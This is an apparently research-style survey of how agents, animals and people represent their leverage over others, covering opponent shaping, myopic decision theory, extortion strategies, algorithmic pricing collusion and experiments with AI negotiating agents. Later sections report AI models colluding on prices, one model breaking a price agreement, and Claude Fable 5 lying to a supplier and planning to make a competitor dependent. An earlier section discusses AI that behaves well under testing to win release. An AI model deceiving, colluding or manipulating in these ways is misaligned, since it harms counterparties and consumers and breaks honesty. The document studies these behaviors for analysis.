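Knobbout and Vreeswijk note that teaching works well against followers but can otherwise lead to miscoordination. If each water company brings 45 pallets to teach the other to bring fewer, the price falls to cost and neither makes a profit. An agent that recognizes its own influence but not its rival's can therefore do worse than one that recognizes neither.

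### What the teacher has to know

Rowena needs to know how Colin will respond, and so does the opponent in the game with three columns. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) showed that a player cannot, in general, find this out during play. They constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the steering player uses, in one of these games some no-regret learner will keep the steering player's payoff below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. This is true even if the steering player knows it is in one of these two games, because the learner's behavior need not show which.

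However, the steering player only needs to know the learner's response function, which gives the learner's best reply to each mix of moves, not the learner's exact payoffs. With a good enough estimate of this function, the steering player can get close to the Stackelberg value by choosing a slightly cautious mix, one against which the learner's best reply is clearly better than its other options.

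Zhang and colleagues also show how some learners reveal this information. Suppose the learner has two moves and always shifts toward the one that would have been better in the last round. The steering player also has two moves and starts by playing each with 50% probability. It watches which way the learner shifts, then changes the probability of its first move to 25% or 75%, and keeps halving the range. After ten steps it knows to within about a tenth of a percentage point the probability at which the learner's preference changes. In the other case they analyze, the learner may have many moves, but the steering player knows the learner's update rule. It plays each of its own moves repeatedly and infers the learner's payoffs from how the learner adjusts.

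Both methods assume that the steering player can see the learner's probabilities, which a supplier can't learn from a buyer's single offer. A negotiator that ignores its own influence is therefore safer when the other side doesn't know its goals or how it learns. If a company uses the same bargaining software in thousands of deals, however, suppliers have many chances to learn both.

### Shaping how others learn

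In machine learning, opponent shaping means training an agent to influence how other agents learn, instead of treating them as a fixed part of the environment. An early method from 2018, LOLA, calculates how the agent's behavior will change its opponent's next learning step and uses this in the agent's own learning. As *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, LOLA learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners end up defecting. But LOLA has to know the opponent's learning rule and looks only one step ahead. Later methods avoid both limits by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game.

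Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried this with two copies of a small language model, Google's gemma-2-2b-it. The copies played five episodes of 20 rounds each. One copy, the ordinary learner, saw the last round's moves and adjusted itself after every episode to earn more. The other, the shaper, also saw a count of all earlier outcomes and adjusted itself only after all five episodes, so its training rewarded it for changes it had caused in the learner. After 200 to 300 repetitions of this training, the average payoffs per round were:

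| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. In chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, it refused to swerve from early on, until the learner always swerved. Giving a learner the extra information without the shaper's training did not have these effects.

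The losses in the first two rows are larger than a no-regret learner could suffer. Against a player who nearly always defects, the learner in the prisoner's dilemma would have earned about 1 point a round by defecting too. In matching pennies, the players choose simultaneously, so the shaper could match the learner's coin almost every time only because the learner had become predictable. Tossing a coin would have saved the learner nearly a dollar a round. An agent that ignores its influence is safe in a zero-sum game if it plays an equilibrium strategy or has a no-regret guarantee, but adapting to what it has seen does not by itself guarantee safety.

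Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare alone. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled for hares, but when one player was a shaper, both tripled their earnings. So an agent that overlooks its influence can also miss gains that would have left nobody worse off. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, in games with two moves and no conversation, and larger models that can talk may be easier or harder to shape.

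A newer method, Advantage Alignment, uses a simple rule for when to help another player. A move's advantage is how much better it is for a player than that player's average. Leaving out the discounting of past and future rounds, an agent trained this way favors moves with a high value of

own advantage + weight × own recent results × other's advantage

The last term favors moves that help the other player when the agent has been doing well lately, and moves that hurt the other player when the agent's recent results are negative. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated economy in which companies can spend money to reduce climate damage. Agents trained with it produced more total wealth than ordinary learners. However, the simulation became a real conflict between private and common interests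 only after the researchers made climate spending 70 times as effective as in the original version.

### Leaving influence out on purpose

Influence over people includes the ability to deceive them, so some AI safety researchers have looked for agent designs that ignore this influence. A 2021 proposal, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, starts from causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends the action with the best causal consequences. An LCDT ("lonely" CDT) agent has a causal diagram that includes agents' decisions. Before it chooses, it cuts the last link in every path from its own decision to anyone else's, and to its own later ones. It then acts as if all those decisions would be the same whatever it did.

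LCDT aims to remove the motive for one kind of deception, in which a system with bad goals behaves well during testing so that its overseers will release it. An LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does can affect the overseers' decision, so it has no reason to pretend and would misbehave during testing, when people can still catch it.

An LCDT agent makes these cuts only when it is deciding. At other times it can keep an accurate model of the world, including its own effects on people. It could therefore know how much leverage it has without using that knowledge to plan. Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness counts only models used in planning, so under that definition the agent would lack strategic awareness of its power over people.

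An agent that ignores its own influence would negotiate badly. Suppose it has to choose among the three offers to the water supplier, which have acceptance chances of 20%, 70% and 90%. If it ignores how its offer affects the supplier's answer, it has to use the same acceptance chance for all three. If it considers the three offers equally likely, that chance is the average, 60%. It then offers $3.20, since a lower price looks better when the chance of acceptance is fixed. It expects to gain $1.08 a case but would gain $0.36 on average, compared with $0.98 for an offer of $3.60.

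An LCDT agent would see no use in promises, threats or persuasion. According to the proposal itself, the agent couldn't even ask a person to open a door, and it would be indifferent between all its answers if its reward depended on a person's approval. It also assumes that its current action can't affect its own later decisions, so it would see no point in asking for a price list before ordering, because the list could only help by changing what it orders.

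The cuts also wouldn't make the agent entirely safe, because they depend on the diagram marking people as agents. If the agent modeled a person as a collection of interacting parts, none of them an agent, it could still find ways to manipulate that person. It could also change what other people's choices lead to, for example by swapping the wires behind two buttons, without expecting to affect which button anyone presses.

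An LCDT agent could still imitate well. Its output has no effect on what the person it imitates would have done, so there is no causal link for LCDT to cut. Suppose its task were to name the price an experienced buyer would offer the water supplier. If that buyer would offer $3.60, the agent would answer $3.60 without considering how the supplier might respond.

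## Using leverage without representing it

The fourth step of the argument is that an agent that does well among people who react must represent its own leverage over them. A program that copies an experienced buyer's offer of $3.60 does as well as an agent that worked out the price, but it may contain no forecast of how the water supplier would respond to an offer of $3.20 or $4.00. Whether the program is a counterexample depends on what "represent" means.

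### Three grades of modeling

An agent *uses* leverage if its behavior suits the way others respond, and does so because they respond that way. It *encodes* leverage if someone could recover, from the agent alone, what others will do after each of its possible moves. It *reasons about* leverage if it can name it, compare it between moves or people, and plan with it. Each grade has its own test:

| Grade | Test |
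|---|---|
| Using | Change how the others respond and repeat the process that produced the agent. Does its behavior change to suit them? |
| Encoding | Study the agent without access to the others. Can you recover their responses to each of its moves? |
| Reasoning | Give the agent a new goal or a new fact, with no chance to practice. Does it choose a suitable move at once? |

The process that produced the agent may be design, training or natural selection. The copying program uses leverage, since a tougher supplier would have taught the buyer to offer more and the program would have copied the higher price. It does not encode leverage, because nobody can work out acceptance chances of 20%, 70% and 90% from the $3.60 offer alone. A program that stored those chances would encode leverage even if its designers had permanently fixed its offer at $3.60.

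To test for reasoning, suppose water becomes scarce and a case is worth $8.00 to the retailer instead of $5.00. An agent that plans with its forecasts multiplies the new gains by the old chances. The results are $0.96 for an offer of $3.20, $3.08 for $3.60 and $3.60 for $4.00, so it switches to $4.00 straight away. The copying program and the one with the fixed offer stay at $3.60 until someone changes them.

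### Influence by a fixed rule

*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* recounts how tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran among strategies proposed by theorists. Against players who never react, constant defection would have earned more. Tit-for-tat won because many of its opponents did react to its moves, so it uses leverage. But the rule is the same whether the opponent is forgiving, vengeful or unresponsive, and it can't be used to predict what an opponent will do next.

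A fixed rule can even secure an unfair share, as Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where mutual defection earns each player 1 point a round, one of their extortion strategies cooperates with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
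|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, these four numbers force the average scores to satisfy

extorter's score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1)

whatever the opponent does. An opponent who always defects gets 1 point a round. If the opponent always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The opponent then averages 3 × 7/11, or 1.91 points, and the extorter averages 3.73, more than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. Opponents who try to raise their own scores therefore end up raising the extorter's score even more. Press and Dyson simulated opponents that improved their play in small steps against a harsher extorter, which took five times the opponent's gain. In all ten runs they show, the opponent ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59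 points to the extorter's 3.94.

The four probabilities depend only on the payoffs and on how much the extorter demands, so they contain no information about the opponent. Press and Dyson write that a player facing an opponent who merely adapts can leave the strategy running and "go to lunch". Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with the demand set at equal shares.

But the opponent may have a theory of mind, which here means seeing the extorter as someone who might change strategy. Such an opponent may refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. An extorter who is willing to change then has to watch for signs of refusal and decide whether to demand less. The fixed rule can't do this, so some of the knowledge needed to extort well has to come from the person who decides when to use the rule.

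People often give in to a program they know won't bargain. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the games were long and the participants knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

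Extorters do badly against each other, though. Each one's gain above 1 point must be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that any advantage they get from recognizing one another won't last, because other strategies will evolve to counteract it.

### Programs that learned to punish a price cut

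People wrote the rules for tit-for-tat and the extortion strategies. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs find their own rules by trial and error in a simulated market. In the main version, two programs that could not communicate each chose one of 15 prices every round and stored only the two prices from the previous round.

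Both programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one number for every possible move in every possible situation. With 225 pairs of previous prices and 15 new prices to choose from, each table had 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit from charging price a in situation s and then always choosing the price that looks best, with later profits counting for a little less. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

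new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + γ × best Q in the new situation]

α sets how fast the program learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. Suppose the entry for a price cut is $200, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.95. The cut brings a profit of $14, and the best entry in the new situation is $180. The part in brackets is $14 + 0.95 × $180 = $185, so the entry falls to $198.50. If the rival tends to respond to price cuts with its own, many such updates will give price cuts a low entry.

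The programs experimented a lot at first and then less and less. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically settled on prices that brought them 70% to 90% of the way from competitive to monopoly profits. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one round, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to high prices. It looked as if each program was deterring the other from cutting.

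You can infer little about the rival from a single entry in the table. The number would be almost the same whether the rival punished a cut with one round that cost the program $10 or with two rounds that cost it $5 each. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a reward at the exit. The value of a move depends only on how far from the exit it leads, so you can't tell from the value which of two equally distant squares the move leads to.

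If the rival has settled on a fixed rule and the table's entries are accurate, someone who knows the market could use the whole table to recover the rival's entire response function. Each entry equals this round's profit plus γ times the best entry in the next situation, and both terms depend on the rival's price. For each situation, that person could try all 15 possible rival prices and see which one makes the equation hold.

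Letcher and colleagues proved that this kind of recovery works for almost any reward if the results of moves are not random. If results are partly random, recovery generally requires accurate values for about as many different goals as there are situations. They did not study pricing, but by the same reasoning, a pricing program with one goal might encode a predictable rival's responses and not an erratic rival's.

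However, some of the entries are probably inaccurate. Once a program stops experimenting, its entries for prices it no longer charges date from when its rival was still trying prices at random. Several critics of the 2020 result think such errors explain the high prices. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), earlier studies found that short-sighted programs ended up at competitive prices if they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Other studies got high prices from algorithms that can't punish, or from two programs whose estimation errors moved together.

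According to the paper, even when one program cuts its price, the other matches the cut and prices slowly recover, both programs can be following rules that don't reward or punish anything. To rule this out, a researcher would have to check every way either program could depart from its rule. With two prices, each program has only 16 possible rules, but with 15 prices, the number of possible rules has 265 digits.

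*Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically that both explanations are possible. Under some conditions, the programs learn to punish a price cut forever, while under others they charge the high price whatever happens. A program that always charges the high price gives its rival no reason to keep prices high, so its profits would not show that it uses leverage. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that Q-learning programs don't collude if they experiment enough, and that nobody has shown companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

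### An agent that can pursue many goals

Each of these programs does only one job. An agent that can pursue many goals seems harder to build without a model, and Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect in *General agents contain world models* (2025). The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, in which each move leads to the next state with a fixed probability. It also assumes that the agent can see the state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose at random.

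Someone gives the agent goals with up to n steps, such as "get the supplier to accept $3.60, then get free delivery". Goals can also offer alternatives, any of which will do. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for each goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a certain move leads to a certain result. By giving the agent goals and watching what it does, an observer can then calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

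|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose P is 70% and the agent is always at least 90% as successful as the best possible agent. The estimate is then within 22 percentage points of P if the agent can handle goals with 11 steps, and within 7 points if it can handle goals with 101.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the agent has to offer the supplier $3.60 ten times, and can bet that the supplier will accept either more than r of these offers or at most r. The agent's first move shows which bet it has chosen. If the supplier accepts 70% of the time, the chance of more than six acceptances is 65%, and the chance of more than seven is 38%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is six and on "at most r" when r is seven. An observer can tell from this switch that the true chance of acceptance is around 70%, and more offers make the estimate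 more precise. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. A buyer who cares only about getting the next offer accepted will offer $4.00 whether the acceptance chances for the three prices are 20%, 70% and 90% or 1%, 2% and 3%, so watching the buyer wouldn't reveal which of these suppliers the buyer was dealing with.

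The theorem shows that the agent encodes a model, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses it, for example to make plans. They also tested agents that failed completely at some goals and so did not satisfy the theorem's conditions. In a random world with 20 states and five moves, the average error of the recovered model still fell as these agents learned to handle longer goals.

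*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as they are more than half as successful as the best possible agent. If an agent doesn't randomize, goals with just two alternatives are enough to recover its model. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent is not competent across the whole set of goals, its behavior may fit a different model as well as the true one. An agent that handles suppliers well and regulators badly might have an accurate model of suppliers only.

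### Opponents who change and agents with one goal

The theorem can cover a world that contains other people if they follow fixed rules and have limited memories, with what they remember included in the state. Against tit-for-tat, the state includes the agent's last move, and the opponent's response function is the probabilities of its next move. An agent would have to encode its leverage over such an opponent if it could make the opponent follow many different sequences of moves, such as cooperating three times, defecting twice, then cooperating again.

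Real opponents often don't meet these conditions. If they are learning too, data from past rounds describes opponents who have since changed, a problem that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls policy drift. Each side may also be trying to work out what the other expects it to do. The state could include everything the opponent has learned, but the agent usually couldn't see it. A supplier who stops dealing with a buyer after one insulting offer also violates the requirement that the agent can reach any state from any other.

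An agent with only one goal needs to know much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent that maximizes a single reward in a world with n states and m moves. If every possible world is equally likely beforehand, the agent's behavior contains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about its world. With ten states and four moves, that is 20 bits, just enough to list the best move in each state. A full description of this world would take 360 probabilities. A program with one bargaining job may therefore behave perfectly while its behavior reveals nothing about how others would respond to most of its moves.

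A program's stored values may contain more than its behavior shows. Letcher and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach four positions, then used its stored values to recover a model of how the arm moves. By planning with this model, they found nearly optimal ways to reach a target speed, although the arm had trained only on positions. Someone could use a bargaining program's stored values in the same way, so that another program could reason about leverage that the first only encodes.

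### Reading behavior and reading minds

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about animals since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. In an experiment that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for the piece that a barrier hid from its rival, so it seemed to understand what the rival could see.

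Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected that the chimpanzee might only have learned a rule about behavior, such as "a dominant chimpanzee goes for food it has been facing". A chimpanzee following that rule would act the same way in this experiment as one that understood what its rival could see. To tell the two apart, researchers need a situation in which a chimpanzee can predict its rival's behavior by understanding what the rival sees, but not by applying a learned rule.

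In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues let apes find out whether a new kind of barrier was see-through. The apes then watched a film in which someone moved an object while an actor was behind such a barrier. Those that had found the barrier opaque tended to look first at the place where the actor had last seen the object. Rules about how others behave around barriers do not easily explain this, because the apes had learned about this barrier only from their own experience of it.

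A behavior-reader that knows what its rival will do after each of its own moves already has a response function, so it encodes its leverage. This is true whichever side is right about chimpanzees. Understanding what others see and believe helps mainly in new situations. Cifuentes found something similar when he extended the theorem to worlds that the agent can't fully observe. The agent must know about hidden states if its goals refer to them, as in "make the supplier trust us", but it may not need to if its goals refer only to what it can observe, as in "make the supplier say yes".

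The same question arises with language models. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B learned to forecast an opponent's moves accurately when it had a description of the opponent, but its error was more than four times as large without one. The paper concludes that better play is evidence of adaptation but not, by itself, of a theory of mind. It recommends tests in which different opponents give the same simple cues, and in which an agent that understood the opponents' beliefs would act differently from one that only reacted to the cues.

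### How close is close enough

Carlsmith's "close enough" standard avoids much of this dispute because it requires only that a system's behavior can be predicted as if it planned with a model. Someone who applies the standard has to decide which situations the predictions should cover, since a fixed rule and a careful planner can behave identically in a single familiar game.

Systems that use leverage without representing it often behave differently from planners in other situations. Against an opponent who always cooperates, a planner who understood this would defect every time and earn 5 points a round. The extorter still cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and earns 3.73. If the costs of Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs doubled overnight, a planner would recalculate its price at once, but the programs would need many more rounds of trial and error. Neither the extorter nor the pricing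 programs behave enough like a planner to count as planning with a model of their leverage. Carlsmith left some cases open, including AlphaStar, a program that carries out complex long-term strategies in the game StarCraft.

An agent that satisfies the theorem's conditions comes much closer. It responds well to many different new goals, and one would test whether it plans with its model by checking for the same ability. The theorem can't show whether the agent does plan this way, but anyone who assumed so would usually predict its behavior correctly, which is what matters by Carlsmith's standard. The agent still might not be able to name its leverage or explain it to a manager.

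The fourth step therefore holds at the level of encoding for agents that can pursue many multi-step goals among people whose reactions are reasonably stable. If an agent has one narrow job, its competence shows at most that it uses leverage, and even that is doubtful where something else could explain its success, as with the pricing programs. A program that a company buys only to haggle over water may contain no recoverable model of the company's suppliers. If the company instead uses a general-purpose assistant that can also pursue many other goals with those suppliers, it should expect the assistant to contain such a model.

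## What experiments find in people and in AI agents

People, like general-purpose AI assistants, can pursue many goals with the same supplier, so they too should have some model of how others respond to them. Experimenters can look for this model by measuring how well a player does, asking for the player's own account, or scanning a person's brain or examining a program's internal states. These three kinds of evidence don't always agree.

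### The inspection game

Every day an employee decides whether to work or shirk, and at the same time the employer decides whether to inspect. The employee earns money by working on a day with an inspection or shirking on a day without one, and otherwise earns nothing. The employer wants to inspect when the employee shirks and not when the employee works. As in matching pennies, neither can affect the other's choice on the same day, but over many days each reacts to what the other has done.

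Researchers compare three models of how the employee might learn:

- Reward learning: repeat whatever has paid best, without thinking about the employer.
- Fictitious play: track how often the employer has inspected, and best-respond to that.
- Influence learning: do the same, but also allow for the employer's reaction to one's own choices.

Let p be the chance of an inspection that the employee expects. A simple version of influence learning updates it after each day like this:

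new p = p + η × (I − p) + κ × (S − s)

I is 1 if the employer inspected and 0 if not. S is 1 if the employee shirked and 0 if not, and s is the employee's estimate of how likely the employer thought shirking was. The weight η measures how much the employee learns from the employer's moves, and κ measures how much the employee expects the employer to learn from the employee's moves. In fictitious play, κ is zero.

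Suppose p and s are both 50%, η is 0.2 and κ is 0.4, and the employee shirks and isn't caught. A reward learner will shirk again because shirking was rewarded. A fictitious player lowers p to 40% and also shirks again. An influence learner reasons that the employer has just seen some shirking and is now more likely to check, so it raises p to 60% and works next time. Frequent switching is therefore a sign of influence learning.

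Alan Hampton and colleagues scanned people's brains during this game in *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans* (2008). Frith and Frith report in *The social brain* (2010) that influence learning explained the players' choices best. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tracked the rewards a player should expect given their influence. Activity in the posterior superior temporal sulcus tracked the difference between a player's expected and actual influence. These brain signals are evidence that people encode their leverage, because they match quantities that only the influence model contains.

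But a signal can be present in a part of the brain that the player doesn't need for the task. Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026), in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, gave the game to 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, 16 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 73 with no damage. All of them played 150 rounds as the employee, against a program they believed was another person. The three groups earned about the same and relied on influence learning to about the same degree. The people with medial prefrontal damage differed only in taking longer to decide, apparently because they wanted more evidence before choosing.

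Across all 122 participants, those who relied more on influence learning earned more, with a correlation of 0.52. The researchers designed the employer program so that influence learning would be the best strategy against it, so the correlation doesn't show how well it would work against a human employer.

The choices themselves hardly distinguish the models. Hsieh and colleagues scored each one by how well it fitted a participant's choices and response times, with a penalty for complexity:

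| Model | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Influence learning | 306.28 |
| Reward learning | 307.42 |
| Fictitious play | 308.37 |
| Influence learning based on the last round only | 311.27 |

The influence model scores better, but only by about one point for the average participant, so someone looking at a typical person's 150 choices might not be able to tell whether that person was thinking about the employer at all.

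### Differences between people

In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi sorted players by the model that fitted each one best. For most players, this was influence learning. For nearly a third, it was a simpler model, and fewer than a tenth of all players were best described as reward learners. In the game, one of the two players had a high-paying move that was tempting to choose too often. Only 15% of players in that role won more points than their opponents, and those who relied more on influence learning lost by less. So people can play such a game with little or no model of their influence, but some of them do worse as a result.

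Influence learning may not be the best description even of the more sophisticated players. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) studied 553 people playing versions of rock-paper-scissors. In their model, a player estimates how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking and thinks one step further. An opponent who thinks no steps ahead mostly repeats recent moves. An opponent who thinks one step ahead plays the move that beats what you have been playing, so you can win by countering that move. This model explained people's choices better than reward learning, fictitious play or influence learning. About 80% of participants who faced programs with three levels of sophistication adapted to all three.

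To beat the one-step opponent, a player still has to predict how that opponent will react to the player's past moves. But the same moves affect an opponent who thinks two steps ahead differently, so a player who adapts to both can't be relying on one fixed estimate of their own influence.

Even people who can reason this way don't always do it. In *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), people played against programs that modeled the players' thinking. Participants who believed they were playing against each other beat the sophisticated programs, while those who believed they were gambling as in a casino lost to them. A person may therefore fail to use their leverage because they don't realize that anything is reacting to them.

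### Seeing influence where there is none

The opposite mistake is also common. In *Humans use forward thinking to exploit social controllability*, Na, Chung and colleagues (2021) had 48 people respond to a series of offers for splitting $20. They received their share if they accepted an offer and nothing that round if they refused. They believed each offer came from a different member of one of two teams, but a program made all the offers.

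With one team, each refusal raised the next offer by $0, $1 or $2 with equal probability, and each acceptance lowered it in the same way. Offers stayed between $1 and $9. Someone who accepted everything would soon get $1 a round. Someone who held out for at least $8 would refuse half of the offers but earn about $4.17 a round in the long run. With the other team, offers varied randomly around $5 whatever the participant did, so accepting everything earned the most.

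Nobody told the participants about the difference, but they partly worked it out:

| | With influence | Without influence |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer received | $5.90 | $4.80 |
| Refusals of offers from $4 to $6 | 66% | 45% |
| Refusals of offers from $7 to $9 | 28% | 8% |
| Control they believed they had, out of 100% | 65.9% | 43.7% |
| Rise in the next offer they seemed to expect after refusing | $1.33 | $0.98 |
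| Actual average rise from refusing | about $1.00 | $0 |

Na and colleagues inferred the expected rises from people's choices, using a model in which people add up what they will get now and in later rounds and may also dislike unfair offers. Looking two rounds ahead explained the choices better than looking only at the current offer, and looking further ahead added little. An online study of 1,342 people gave similar results.

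People's choices also suggest that they imagined having control. They refused offers as if doing so would raise the next one by almost a dollar, although refusing had no effect. The 43.7% alone would be weak evidence of this, because someone with no idea might also choose a number near the middle of the scale.

These participants come close to the highest of the three grades of modeling, which is reasoning about leverage. They could report that they had more leverage over one team than the other, and their choices fitted a plan based on it. Yet they greatly overestimated their leverage over the team they couldn't influence, which shows that an agent can represent its leverage and still be badly wrong about how much it has.

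### Players who teach

Some people accept a loss now to change what an opponent will do later. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, call this strategic teaching. For example, a borrower might repay early loans so that lenders keep lending, then default on the last one.

The model assumes two kinds of players. Adaptive players respond only to their own experience. Sophisticated players forecast everyone else's behavior and choose the best response to it, and the farsighted ones forecast several rounds ahead. A farsighted player compares whole sequences of moves, including how the adaptive players would learn from each one, and chooses the sequence with the highest present value.

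Camerer and colleagues estimated this model using data from guessing games and repeated games of trust. It described and predicted behavior better than a model in which everybody only adapts. It also predicted better than a standard account of reputation, in which players try to work out what type of person they are dealing with.

The model also explains why it matters whether players keep the same partner. Teaching benefits a player only if they will meet the pupil again, whereas an adaptive player would behave the same way with a fixed partner as with a new stranger each round. Camerer and colleagues added teachers to the model partly because of evidence that people do behave differently in the two cases.

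### Programs that negotiate

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, was an early program that negotiated with people in ordinary language. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average.

Cicero predicted the other players' moves from the board and its conversations with them, and used those predictions to choose its own moves. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan. Because the predictions depended on the conversation, someone could in principle have given Cicero different messages and seen how it expected each one to change a player's next move. To that extent, it encoded the influence of its messages. But its designers wrote that it considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn, and did not model how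 its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. It could therefore benefit from an ally's trust without having calculated how much that trust would help it five turns later.

Later negotiating agents are often general language models with written instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote such instructions for a small model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents bargained over a chair, a lease and a job offer, and the researchers analyzed about 120,000 of the negotiations.

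The warm agents did better because they reached deals more often. When they reached one, they got less from it than other agents did, while dominant agents got more. An entrant deciding how tough to make an agent therefore faced the same tradeoff as the parties in Rasmusen's model, between a larger share and a lower risk that the talks would collapse.

These results show that the agents used leverage, but much of this may be due to the people who instructed them. Entrants could test their agents in a practice environment and rewrite the instructions based on what worked. An agent told to stay friendly can do well without predicting what would happen if it were rude. The winning entry combined traditional methods of preparing for a negotiation with techniques specific to AI. This suggests that explicit planning helped, but we can't tell from the score what the model itself understood about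 its opponents.

### Pricing without years of practice

The pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that long training and the risk of exploitation by competitors were obstacles to using such programs in practice. Language models start with a great deal of information about business and can work from plain instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether these models can reach high prices faster.

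The language models soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Their written plans suggest that they did so partly to avoid a price war. Avoiding a price cut because a rival would respond to it involves reasoning about that response, and the models had not learned to do this from a long history of price wars in this market.

However, small and seemingly harmless changes in the instructions changed the prices substantially. A model might therefore keep its price high partly because of the wording of its task, and then produce a sensible business reason for it. An experimenter could test whether the model responds to its rival by keeping the wording the same and changing how the rival reacts to price cuts.

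### A year in the vending business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has given language models a business to run. In its original test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model could search for products, exchange emails and send an assistant program to stock a vending machine, collect the cash and set the prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version, which simulates a year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the model. In another version, several models run competing machines and can write to each other.

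In a simulated vending contest reported in July 2026, the three competing AI models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, which Reece (2026) quotes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody should sell for less than $2.15. The other two agreed, and Sol then cut its price to $2.14, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) identifies the other two models as Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

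Sol's trick depended on two kinds of influence. Its proposal had to persuade its rivals to keep their prices up, and its lower price then had to attract their customers. But the rivals could see what Sol had done and react, so breaking an agreement may be profitable today but make the next proposal less convincing. Sol's final position is not evidence that it judged this tradeoff well.

The models' written plans are more informative than their balances. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The model expected the deal to be profitable and to create "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price.

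Both plans target what determines the other side's answer. The first is meant to remove the competitor's outside options, and the second is meant to make the supplier believe that Fable 5's outside option is better than it is. Honesty aside, this is what a negotiator who understands where leverage comes from does. It is good evidence of the highest grade, because the model named a source of leverage and built a plan around it in circumstances it had to work out for itself.

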